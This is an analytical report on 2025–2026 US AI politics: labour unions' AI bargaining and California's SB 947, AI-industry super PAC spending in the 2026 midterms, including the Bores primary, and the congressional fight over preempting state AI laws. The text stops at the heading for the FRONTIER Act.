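In October 2025 the AFL-CIO set out its national programme, calling for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, worker training, transparency about where employers use AI, and a role for workers in research and development. The federation also called for copyright protection, which matters to the actors, musicians and writers in its member unions. In December 2023 it had formed a partnership with Microsoft, which agreed to share information about AI trends with unions and consider their views.

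Bargaining can produce binding rules sooner than legislation. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract with the film and television studios ended a 118-day strike, and 78% of members who voted approved it. Before using a digital replica of an actor, a studio must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use and obtain consent. If the replica comes from the actor's work on a production, the studio must pay for the days the actor would have needed to perform the scenes in person. A studio that wants to use a wholly synthetic performer must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

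SAG-AFTRA's contract did not include the ban some members wanted on studios training AI on old performances. It also binds only the companies that signed it, so it does not cover an outside advertiser who clones an actor's voice with a cheap app. This gap helps explain why the union has put so much effort into the NO FAKES Act.

Most American workers have no union contract, so unions also seek state laws. In 2025 the California Federation of Labor Unions backed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". BenefitsPRO (2025) quoted the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, as saying that "bosses should have souls". The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, and required them to notify workers and job applicants in writing when they used such systems in employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. According to National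 Law Review, he shared the bill author's concern but objected to notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced SB 947 in 2026. The June version required a notice only after an employer had disciplined or dismissed someone, or cut off a gig worker's access to jobs, and only if the employer had relied primarily on an automated system. Such an employer also had to have a person investigate independently and look for other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation. If that person couldn't corroborate the system's output, the employer couldn't act on it. *SB 947* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's analysis of the bill, cites a software developer whose employer's system mistakenly dismissed him and locked him out of the building. He missed three weeks of work without pay before the employer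 corrected the mistake.

The union federation has weaker evidence of how common such decisions are. It cites a survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about staff and 20% of those let it make the final decision. That would be about one manager in eight, but the figure doesn't measure how many decisions were mistaken.

Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The narrower notice rule addressed his main complaint, though that may not have been the only reason he signed. Public concern about AI had grown since his veto, and he was signing dozens of technology bills in his last month of bill decisions. He also vetoed several other bills that unions wanted, including one that would have restricted employers from replacing mental health workers with AI. Before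 the signing, McNerney's office said SB 947 would be the first law of its kind in the country.

### Agreement and disagreement with safety advocates

Unions and existential-risk organisations have supported some of the same bills. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, the frontier safety bill that he vetoed. McNerney wrote both the union bill and SB 813, a law on independent assessments of AI safety risks. On the day Newsom signed SB 813, McNerney said in a statement that powerful AI systems posed "real threats to humanity" (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

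The groups have also defended state laws together. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI rules in July 2025, the RIAA praised senators Blackburn and Cantwell for protecting artists. Copyright holders had reason to object to the ban because it could have threatened laws such as the ELVIS Act.

That alliance depends on what Congress offers. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to pass the NO FAKES Act and children's online safety bills in return for blocking state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). A record company could reasonably accept such a deal, since it would trade a few state protections for a national one. An organisation worried about extinction would lose California's rules on frontier developers and gain nothing that reduced that risk.

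They also want different things from the AI industry. According to TheWrap, Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, argues that Hollywood isn't afraid of new technology and that artists already license their likenesses to AI companies. Once those licences bring in substantial money, copyright holders have a reason to want the industry to grow. Paying for every song in a training set also doesn't make the model safer.

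A few researchers try to connect job losses with existential risk. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that safety research concentrates on misuse and existential risk and neglects the loss of livelihoods. They cite a study that found 21% fewer online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release. They also suggest that replacing human labour could weaken people's control over society, because governments and companies currently depend on people to work, vote and buy. If that's right, a union bargaining over automation is also working on a problem that existential-risk organisations care about. The argument concerns gradual change, though, and such bargaining would do little to protect against a model that escapes its developer in the near future.

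### Costs to users, small developers and new artists

Hazra and colleagues accuse AI companies of rent-seeking, or using political pressure to gain income at other people's expense. Critics can make the same accusation against copyright holders. Large developers can afford to license training data. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Startups and university laboratories could not pay anything close to that, so a general licensing requirement might leave only the richest developers able to train competitive models. Users would probably pay more too.

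New artists might not gain much either. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fund divides $100 million a year equally among 10 million works, or $10 a work. A company that owns 2 million works receives $20 million, while a novelist with one book receives $10 and may have had to pay more for the AI tools she used while writing it. Hazra and colleagues favour collective licensing, but its benefit to individual creators would depend on how the fund divided the money. There is a good argument for paying them something, because if AI products take their customers, fewer people will be able to afford to make the work that developers train on.

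The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, objects to the NO FAKES Act. In *Tell Congress* (2026), it argues that a broad property right in a person's look and voice would restrict speech that the First Amendment protects and add another layer of internet censorship. It also thinks the bill could hurt performers, because its safeguards for licensing their likeness to film studios and record labels are too weak, as Complete Music Update (2026) reported. An unknown singer negotiating a first contract would find it hard to refuse such a licence. Performers' unions and record labels both support the bill, but only the labels would gain from licences broad enough to replace the singers.

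The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told the legislature that complying with SB 947 would raise prices and that any misstep could get even the smallest firms sued. They also argued that it would discourage companies from developing tools that reduce bias in personnel decisions. State officials expected enforcement to cost millions of dollars a year. The law covers workers whether or not they belong to a union, and about nine in ten Americans don't, so it benefits union members less exclusively than the Chamber's complaint might suggest. The June version did let unions waive its rules in contracts that gave workers other protection from algorithmic management, which would give unions something to trade in bargaining that other workers lack.

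## Super PACs and the 2026 elections

Lobbyists mostly deal with current officeholders. Election spending can change who holds office and make the winners wary of offending the people who paid for it. Most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms came from two rival super PAC networks, Leading the Future and Public First.

Leading the Future and Public First are closer on policy than their fight suggests. Both accept some AI rules and want to protect children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). They differ mainly over federal preemption, which Leading the Future wants and Public First has fought. But Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive approach.

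### How the two networks are built

Public First has the same structure as Leading the Future, with a central super PAC, an arm for each party and an affiliated 501(c)(4). Leading the Future's arms are Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Public First's are Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The same donors can therefore support a conservative in Texas and a Democrat in the Bronx through groups whose names don't mention AI.

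Most of the money for Leading the Future's super PACs enters at the centre of the network, under the donors' own names. Citation Needed lists $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, in four gifts of $12.5 million. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Together, the four gave about 93% of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs raised. The network announced a larger sum, more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total included affiliated groups, and outsiders cannot check how much the network's non-profit, Build American AI, received.

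Most of the money in Public First's network goes first to the non-profit Public First Action, which then passes it to the super PACs. By 30 September the three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million, excluding transfers between them, and about $24.3 million of it came from the non-profit, based on their pages in the campaign finance tracker run by the news site Transformer (*Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026; *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026; *Public First*, 2026). A voter who looks up the donor for that money, roughly four-fifths of the total, finds only the name of another political group. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* noted that, of the two networks' non-profits, only Public First Action was passing money to super PACs.

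Public First Action also helped Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator running for the House, by giving $2 million to the Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. Neither group disclosed the arrangement before Rutinel won the primary, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, alleges in its complaint against Leading the Future that Think Big and American Mission broke the law by routing virtually all of their payments through shell companies. If that is right, the public can see who gave the money but not who ultimately received it.

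Meta has a separate super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, described it as partly an effort to counter state AI regulation. The Texas Tribune reported that a committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, where the company owns data centres.

### How much Anthropic gave

Published figures for Anthropic's contribution to Public First range from $20 million to $40 million. Federal filings don't show the company's total because its money went to the non-profit, but they do show donations from its staff. The *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) that Public First's central super PAC filed for April to June lists eight donors, none of them companies. Six worked at Anthropic and gave a combined $3.15 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

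The best evidence of how much Anthropic gave is its own announcement of a $40 million total, made up of equal gifts in February and July 2026. Most sources that say $20 million predate the second gift. Scripps News reported that half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised came from Anthropic, but this seems to compare Anthropic's July total with the group's June total. When the group announced the $80 million in June, a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic's share was then at most a quarter.

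The filings are consistent with Anthropic's ban on using either gift in elections. Other donors had given Public First Action about $60 million by June, far more than the $24.3 million it passed to the super PACs. But Anthropic's gifts can still support election spending indirectly, because if they pay for polling and advertising on policy, the group can spend more of its other money on candidates.

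### What the totals cover

Bloomberg published the fullest tally after the election, in an article carried by NDTV Profit, and it showed Public First outspending its rival. But federal filings show that the rival spent more on independent expenditures. These are payments for advertisements, mail and similar material that urge people to vote for or against a candidate, made without coordinating with a campaign.

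| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total midterm spending, Bloomberg's tally | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in federal races | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The $63 million figure came from Public First itself. Money it gave to other groups, such as the Latino Victory Fund, probably explains some of the gap between that figure and the filings. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The federal figures omit Leading the Future's spending on state politics, which included more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida.

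The counts of winners cover only congressional races. Two of Leading the Future's 48 races, including a close Senate contest in Mississippi, had no declared winner when Bloomberg counted, so the group's final count of winners should be between 41 and 43. Public First's ten winners include Rutinel and Wiener, each the architect of a state AI law.

Earlier tallies looked better for both sides because they counted primaries. In July, CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held. Public First had lost one race in 11. Some candidates who won later primaries then lost in November. Scott Singer, for example, won a Republican primary in Florida after Public First spent about $1.6 million supporting him and opposing a rival. He then lost the general election to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had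 supported in his primary.

### Why a high win rate proves little

A donor can get a high win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. If each of 48 candidates has a 90% chance of winning without help, a group that backs all of them can expect about 43 winners even if its advertisements persuade nobody.

In May, Leading the Future announced support for Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, all endorsed by President Trump (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that by November both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections, and that Leading the Future's remaining choices were mostly in safe seats. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only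 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections (summarised in HR NEWS, 2026).

Kevin Hern, the Oklahoma candidate, could count as a success for both sides. He also had about $800,000 in support from Public First's Republican arm, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

The winners also had no mandate on AI, because most of the networks' advertisements in Texas did not mention it. An American Mission advertisement presented Chris Gober, a lawyer running for a House seat there, as a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned technology only in terms of investment that would help to "defeat China", so voters who saw it learned nothing about state AI laws. The group accounted for nearly half of all advertising on Gober's behalf in the primary, according to the Texas Tribune, and may well have helped him.

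The Democratic wave distorted the win-loss records of both Leading the Future and Public First. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Several of Public First's losing candidates were Republicans. Rutinel defeated a Republican incumbent, but so did many Democrats who had no help from an AI group. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. With that balance, it could hardly have won 41 of 48 races that year unless most of the Republicans it supported were running in safe seats.

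The winners do not always agree with their backers. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support from the network, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids".

### The Bores primary

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is the closest thing to a direct test of super PAC spending. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for retiring congressman Jerry Nadler's seat. Leading the Future named Bores its first target and began advertising against him in December 2025. Think Big eventually spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million for him, four-fifths of its spending on candidates.

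Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Micah Lasher, another assembly member, had 39.1% and Bores had 35%.

Leading the Future could reasonably claim some credit, since the margin was about four points and $8 million buys a lot of advertising in a single district. But Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf.

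Some people think the attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety group, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Calvin sides with Bores in the policy dispute, and a little-known candidate might have gained support during the campaign without the attack. But much of Public First's $15 million might also never have arrived without it, so comparing the two sums doesn't reveal how either affected the race.

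The result did little to change how the district's representative will vote on AI. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future says it also supports the RAISE Act, in the weaker form that Hochul signed, which has lighter reporting duties and smaller penalties. CNBC reported that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. Since both candidates supported the law, the group's expensive campaign makes more sense as a message to other legislators than as an attempt to influence one House seat. Bores said as much when he conceded, telling supporters that powerful people had decided to make him an example.

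### South Carolina

In South Carolina, the industry spent money to support Darline Graham, a Republican defending a Senate seat in the general election. President Trump, who had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, had chosen her for the race. In October, as the seat began to look vulnerable, Leading the Future's network started running advertisements through Building the Future, a new super PAC it had formed to support candidates who favour data centres. The new super PAC spent all of its $2.5 million supporting Graham, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). American Mission's share brought the total to $5.2 million, though earlier reports gave $4.1 million or $4.8 million.

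Graham lost to Annie Andrews, the first Democrat to win a Senate seat in South Carolina in more than two decades. Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". Data centres may have lost Graham votes, but Republicans lost across the country, including in races without AI money. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its most expensive races.

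The contrast with Manhattan suggests that this kind of money has most effect in primaries. All the candidates in the Manhattan primary were Democrats, so voters couldn't choose by party and advertising could do more to shape their opinions. In South Carolina most voters already had a party, and $5.2 million late in the campaign was unlikely to change that. Leading the Future spent most of its money on primaries because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI.

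### The threat borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which also has an arm for each party. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesperson. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $133 million, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. More than $40 million of that supported the Republican who defeated Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and a frequent critic of crypto. They spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Democrat, in California's Senate primary. They also spent about $10 million on each of two Democrats who won Senate seats.

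Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. CNBC presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending, but it might have passed anyway, because Republicans friendly to crypto had just won the White House and the Senate.

According to the deterrent theory, a group can influence many legislators by punishing one. Suppose a representative thinks that sponsoring an AI bill carries a one-in-ten risk of an attack by a super PAC, and that an attack would cut her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. On average, the threat lowers her chance by 2 points. She'll drop the bill if she expects its appeal to voters to raise her chance by 1 point, but sponsor it if she expects 3. A visible defeat like Bores's can raise her estimate of the risk or the damage. When the threat works, the group spends nothing on her,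 so the success doesn't show up in its accounts or its win rate.

Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, thinks politicians across the board will probably at least listen to the industry and may be afraid of angering it. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, doubts that the groups are trying to change anyone's mind. He told the Texas Tribune that their strategy is to "elect kindred spirits", and that new members may have little say over what Congress adopts.

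Fairshake's record in 2026 weakened the threat. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won by about four points, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). Still, Brown had softened his language during the campaign and acknowledged that crypto had a role in the economy, so the threat may have affected what he said.

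A super PAC also needs donors who are willing to fund its threats. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

### Voters and Guardrails Alliance

The threat in the example above fails if supporting AI safeguards wins enough votes. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% said AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in how they voted.

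The second figure probably overstates how many votes AI decided. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, and let voters name several major factors. Shortly before the election, HR NEWS noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. Neither result shows how many people were thinking of extinction, lost jobs or construction near their home.

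Guardrails Alliance tries to make legislators fear the consequences of opposing AI safety rules. Democratic organisers started this super PAC in June 2026 with support from technology workers. It wants strong safety rules and protection for workers, and it opposes what it sees as efforts by AI billionaires to buy elections. It had less than $400,000 at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It later spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzales-Torres, who defeated him. It also spent more than $1 million against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom American Mission had supported and who also lost. Flint's defeat fits the national swing towards Democrats, but Gomez was a sitting Democrat, so his defeat is better evidence that the group made a difference.

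### What would show that the threat worked

The number of AI bills in Congress doesn't show whether legislators are afraid of super PAC spending. Carson says he has seen more bills, but public concern grew during the same months, so the total could have risen even if some members had backed away. A better test would compare legislators who are more and less vulnerable to the spending. If fear of it is changing their behavior, members who face close primaries should have become less willing to sponsor the bills Leading the Future opposes, while members who are retiring or have no serious challenger should not have. The gap should be smaller on subjects such as children's safety, where the two networks largely agree, and it should have widened after Bores lost.

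No one has published such a comparison for AI, and the individual cases are mixed. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. He kept campaigning on the issue, attacked AI super PACs by name, and won a seat in the state senate. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, stressed the importance of American innovation and competitiveness in federal legislation. He may have held that view before receiving the support.

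Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's spending. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill the industry opposes fails if 41 senators decline to support it, and those senators need not explain why. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, cited the 60-vote requirement in urging supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose the candidates the industry supports.

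## Lawmakers' own interests and the fight over federal preemption

Donors, campaigners, lobbyists and super PACs try to influence lawmakers, who also have aims of their own. Members of Congress want their committees to control a subject and their names on the bills that deal with it. They want to win re-election, many want to protect their state's laws, and nearly all say they want the United States to stay ahead of China. These aims help explain why Congress has argued for a year and a half over federal preemption of state AI laws without passing it.

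### Committees and credit

The House sends each bill to the committees that cover its subject. Those committees can hold hearings, rewrite bills and stop the ones they dislike. AI falls under several committees. The House referred the FRONTIER Act both to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space and Technology, and two months later neither had acted on it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

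House leaders can also create a select committee for a single subject, which takes some control away from the permanent committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become Speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule one out for AI, and by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it. Zoe Lofgren, in line to chair the Science committee, has named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. A select committee would take over part of her programme, whether or not she is among those lobbying against it. Jeffries had avoided this quarrel in December 2025, when he set up a House Democratic commission on AI whose co-chairs were to include Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees (Rep. Lofgren's office, 2025).

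The Senate has the same dispute. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a committee of both chambers to deal with AI that automates AI research. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, also backed a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said where he stands. Lau and colleagues also report that members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Committee chairs have no reason to object to a caucus, because it has no formal power over bills.

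Members compete for credit as well. In January 2026 Obernolte announced plans to introduce a Great American AI Act that would make CAISI, the federal AI testing body, permanent, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The plan built on the work of a bipartisan task force he had led with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. In June Obernolte published a much larger draft under the same name, but with Trahan as his Democratic partner. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Lieu, by then a co-chair of Jeffries's commission, and his fellow co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

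They may simply have disliked its terms. But Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) noted that Lieu's panel was already looking for AI policies to take up if Democrats won the House. If Democrats expect to be in charge in seven months, they gain little by sharing credit with Republicans now. Republicans have rival bills too. A draft from Sen. Blackburn's office combines children's online safety rules and a ban on AI companions for minors with an evaluation programme for advanced AI.

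### Re-election, state laws and China

*Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, 107 House Democrats signed a letter asking the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the pre-election recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson instead called off a day of votes, and the recess started early. The minority party has little say over which bills reach the floor, so the letter gave these members something to show voters without committing them to anything.

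A second letter, from ten members of both parties, urged the House to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. It is better evidence of what might pass, because Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu all signed it. Asking for more regulation carries little risk with voters in either party. In a 2026 Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

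Some members also have industry support to consider. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that Leading the Future endorsed Josh Gottheimer, another co-chair of the Democratic commission, although he faced no primary challenger. Bolden reported in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that, after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give committee chairs only to members who reject both federal preemption and money from technology super PACs.

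Before winning House seats, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel each sponsored a state AI law that federal preemption could displace. If the FRONTIER Act were reintroduced unchanged, Wiener would have to vote on a bill that its sponsors say would displace his law, California's SB 53.

Both supporters and opponents of regulation cite rivalry with China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. But fear of China has also led to some of the toughest proposals on AI. In November 2026, Johnson and Jeffries supported adding restrictions on chip sales to the annual defence bill, and one measure under discussion would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China. Such rules would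 cost Nvidia a great deal, so lawmakers who cite China aren't always helping the industry.

### The ten-year moratorium

Members of Congress have made four main preemption proposals since 2025. Each covers a narrower set of state laws than the one before, and the later ones offer more federal regulation in return.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Federal duties for developers |
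|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models | Three years | Safety plans, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No expiry date | Safety plans, audits, outside assessment, emergency orders |
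| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | State laws weaker than the federal rules | Full text not yet published | As in July, with added rules on AI that helps to build new models |

Republicans put the first proposed ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority. Each provision has to concern spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to broadband grants. The bill offered states $500 million for AI development, but not if they regulated AI companies heavily. Democrats said the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back some of the $42.45 billion in existing broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

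The opponents had little in common except that they wanted to keep or pass state laws. Musicians and record labels wanted to keep the ELVIS Act. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media feared for state laws on chatbots and the algorithms that choose what children see. Unions and consumer groups wanted to keep protections that states were already enforcing. State officials stood to lose authority and, according to Democrats, broadband money. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June.

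Existential-risk organisations had fewer state laws to protect, since governors had not yet signed SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They feared losing the chance to pass any such law for a decade, while Congress offered no federal alternative.

Each group wanted to protect something different, so Cruz could try to satisfy some of them separately. On 29 June 2025 he and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemptions covered only laws that didn't place an undue burden on AI, and opponents said this condition could make the exemptions worthless. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and moved to strike the whole ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

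That margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the ban, including Cruz, voted to remove it once they had lost. By November House Republican leaders were trying again, this time through the annual defence bill, and Trump urged them on. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, replied that nothing had changed since the vote "except that more people have been scammed and more kids are dead". Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors objected, and in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill wasn't the best place for the ban.

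### Executive Order 14365 and the March framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later. It created the Justice Department task force, required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and directed other agencies to consider withholding grants from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from Democrats and from Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who said that an executive order "can't block states".

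The order also asked two White House officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft was not to override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or states' own purchase and use of AI, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). Child-safety groups had helped to defeat the moratorium, so the child-safety exemption gave them less reason to oppose the next attempt.

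The order led to little legal change. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's list and related work at two other agencies had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits may have led Colorado to act sooner, though its governor, Jared Polis, already disliked the law.

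On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework proposing that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". It recommended relying on existing agencies instead of creating a new AI regulator. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". The framework only partly addressed this objection, offering a few protections, such as those for voices and likenesses, but hardly any duties for frontier developers.

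The White House and House Republicans then planned to add preemption to children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. It was their third attempt to attach it to other legislation. By June the White House was also offering the NO FAKES Act in exchange for preemption, so it was bargaining with two of the groups Cruz had tried to satisfy a year earlier.

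### The White House considers vetting models

The administration's position shifted in spring 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Until then, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

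National Law Review reported that by early May the administration was considering requiring government clearance before companies released certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. The White House had spent the winter attacking "onerous" state laws, but this rule would have been much stricter than SB 53, which doesn't require anyone's approval to release a model.

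The order Trump signed on 2 June went less far, making the reviews voluntary, Roll Call reported. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described it as a retreat from stricter oversight. Later that month his administration briefly restricted Anthropic's newest models. In September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and two weeks later he announced the companies' promise to police themselves.

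These positions are easier to reconcile if the White House's main aim was to keep the decision for itself. Its officials opposed state rules throughout, but at different times they considered strict federal control, voluntary reviews and no new rules. That made it hard for members of Congress to know what the president would sign. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on 4 June, it was unclear whether the administration supported it.

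### The June draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page House discussion draft, would have banned states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have regulated what happened once a model was on the market and enforced general laws, such as those on fraud. Both the ban and the federal audit requirement for frontier developers would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them.

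Trade associations including the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, while opponents of its preemption clause included the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Haworth said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could not set stricter rules. The Examiner reported that the draft would not override Illinois's new transparency law, but the draft's wording is unclear on this point. A state law that makes a company publish its safety plan before releasing a model arguably regulates both development and release, so a court would probably have had to decide.

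Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, supports frontier safety rules and considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but he thought its "sweeping preemption" made it worse than no bill. Existential-risk organisations had the most to lose from the draft because it left child-safety and consumer laws mostly intact and targeted the laws on model development that these organisations had worked to pass.

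### The FRONTIER Act

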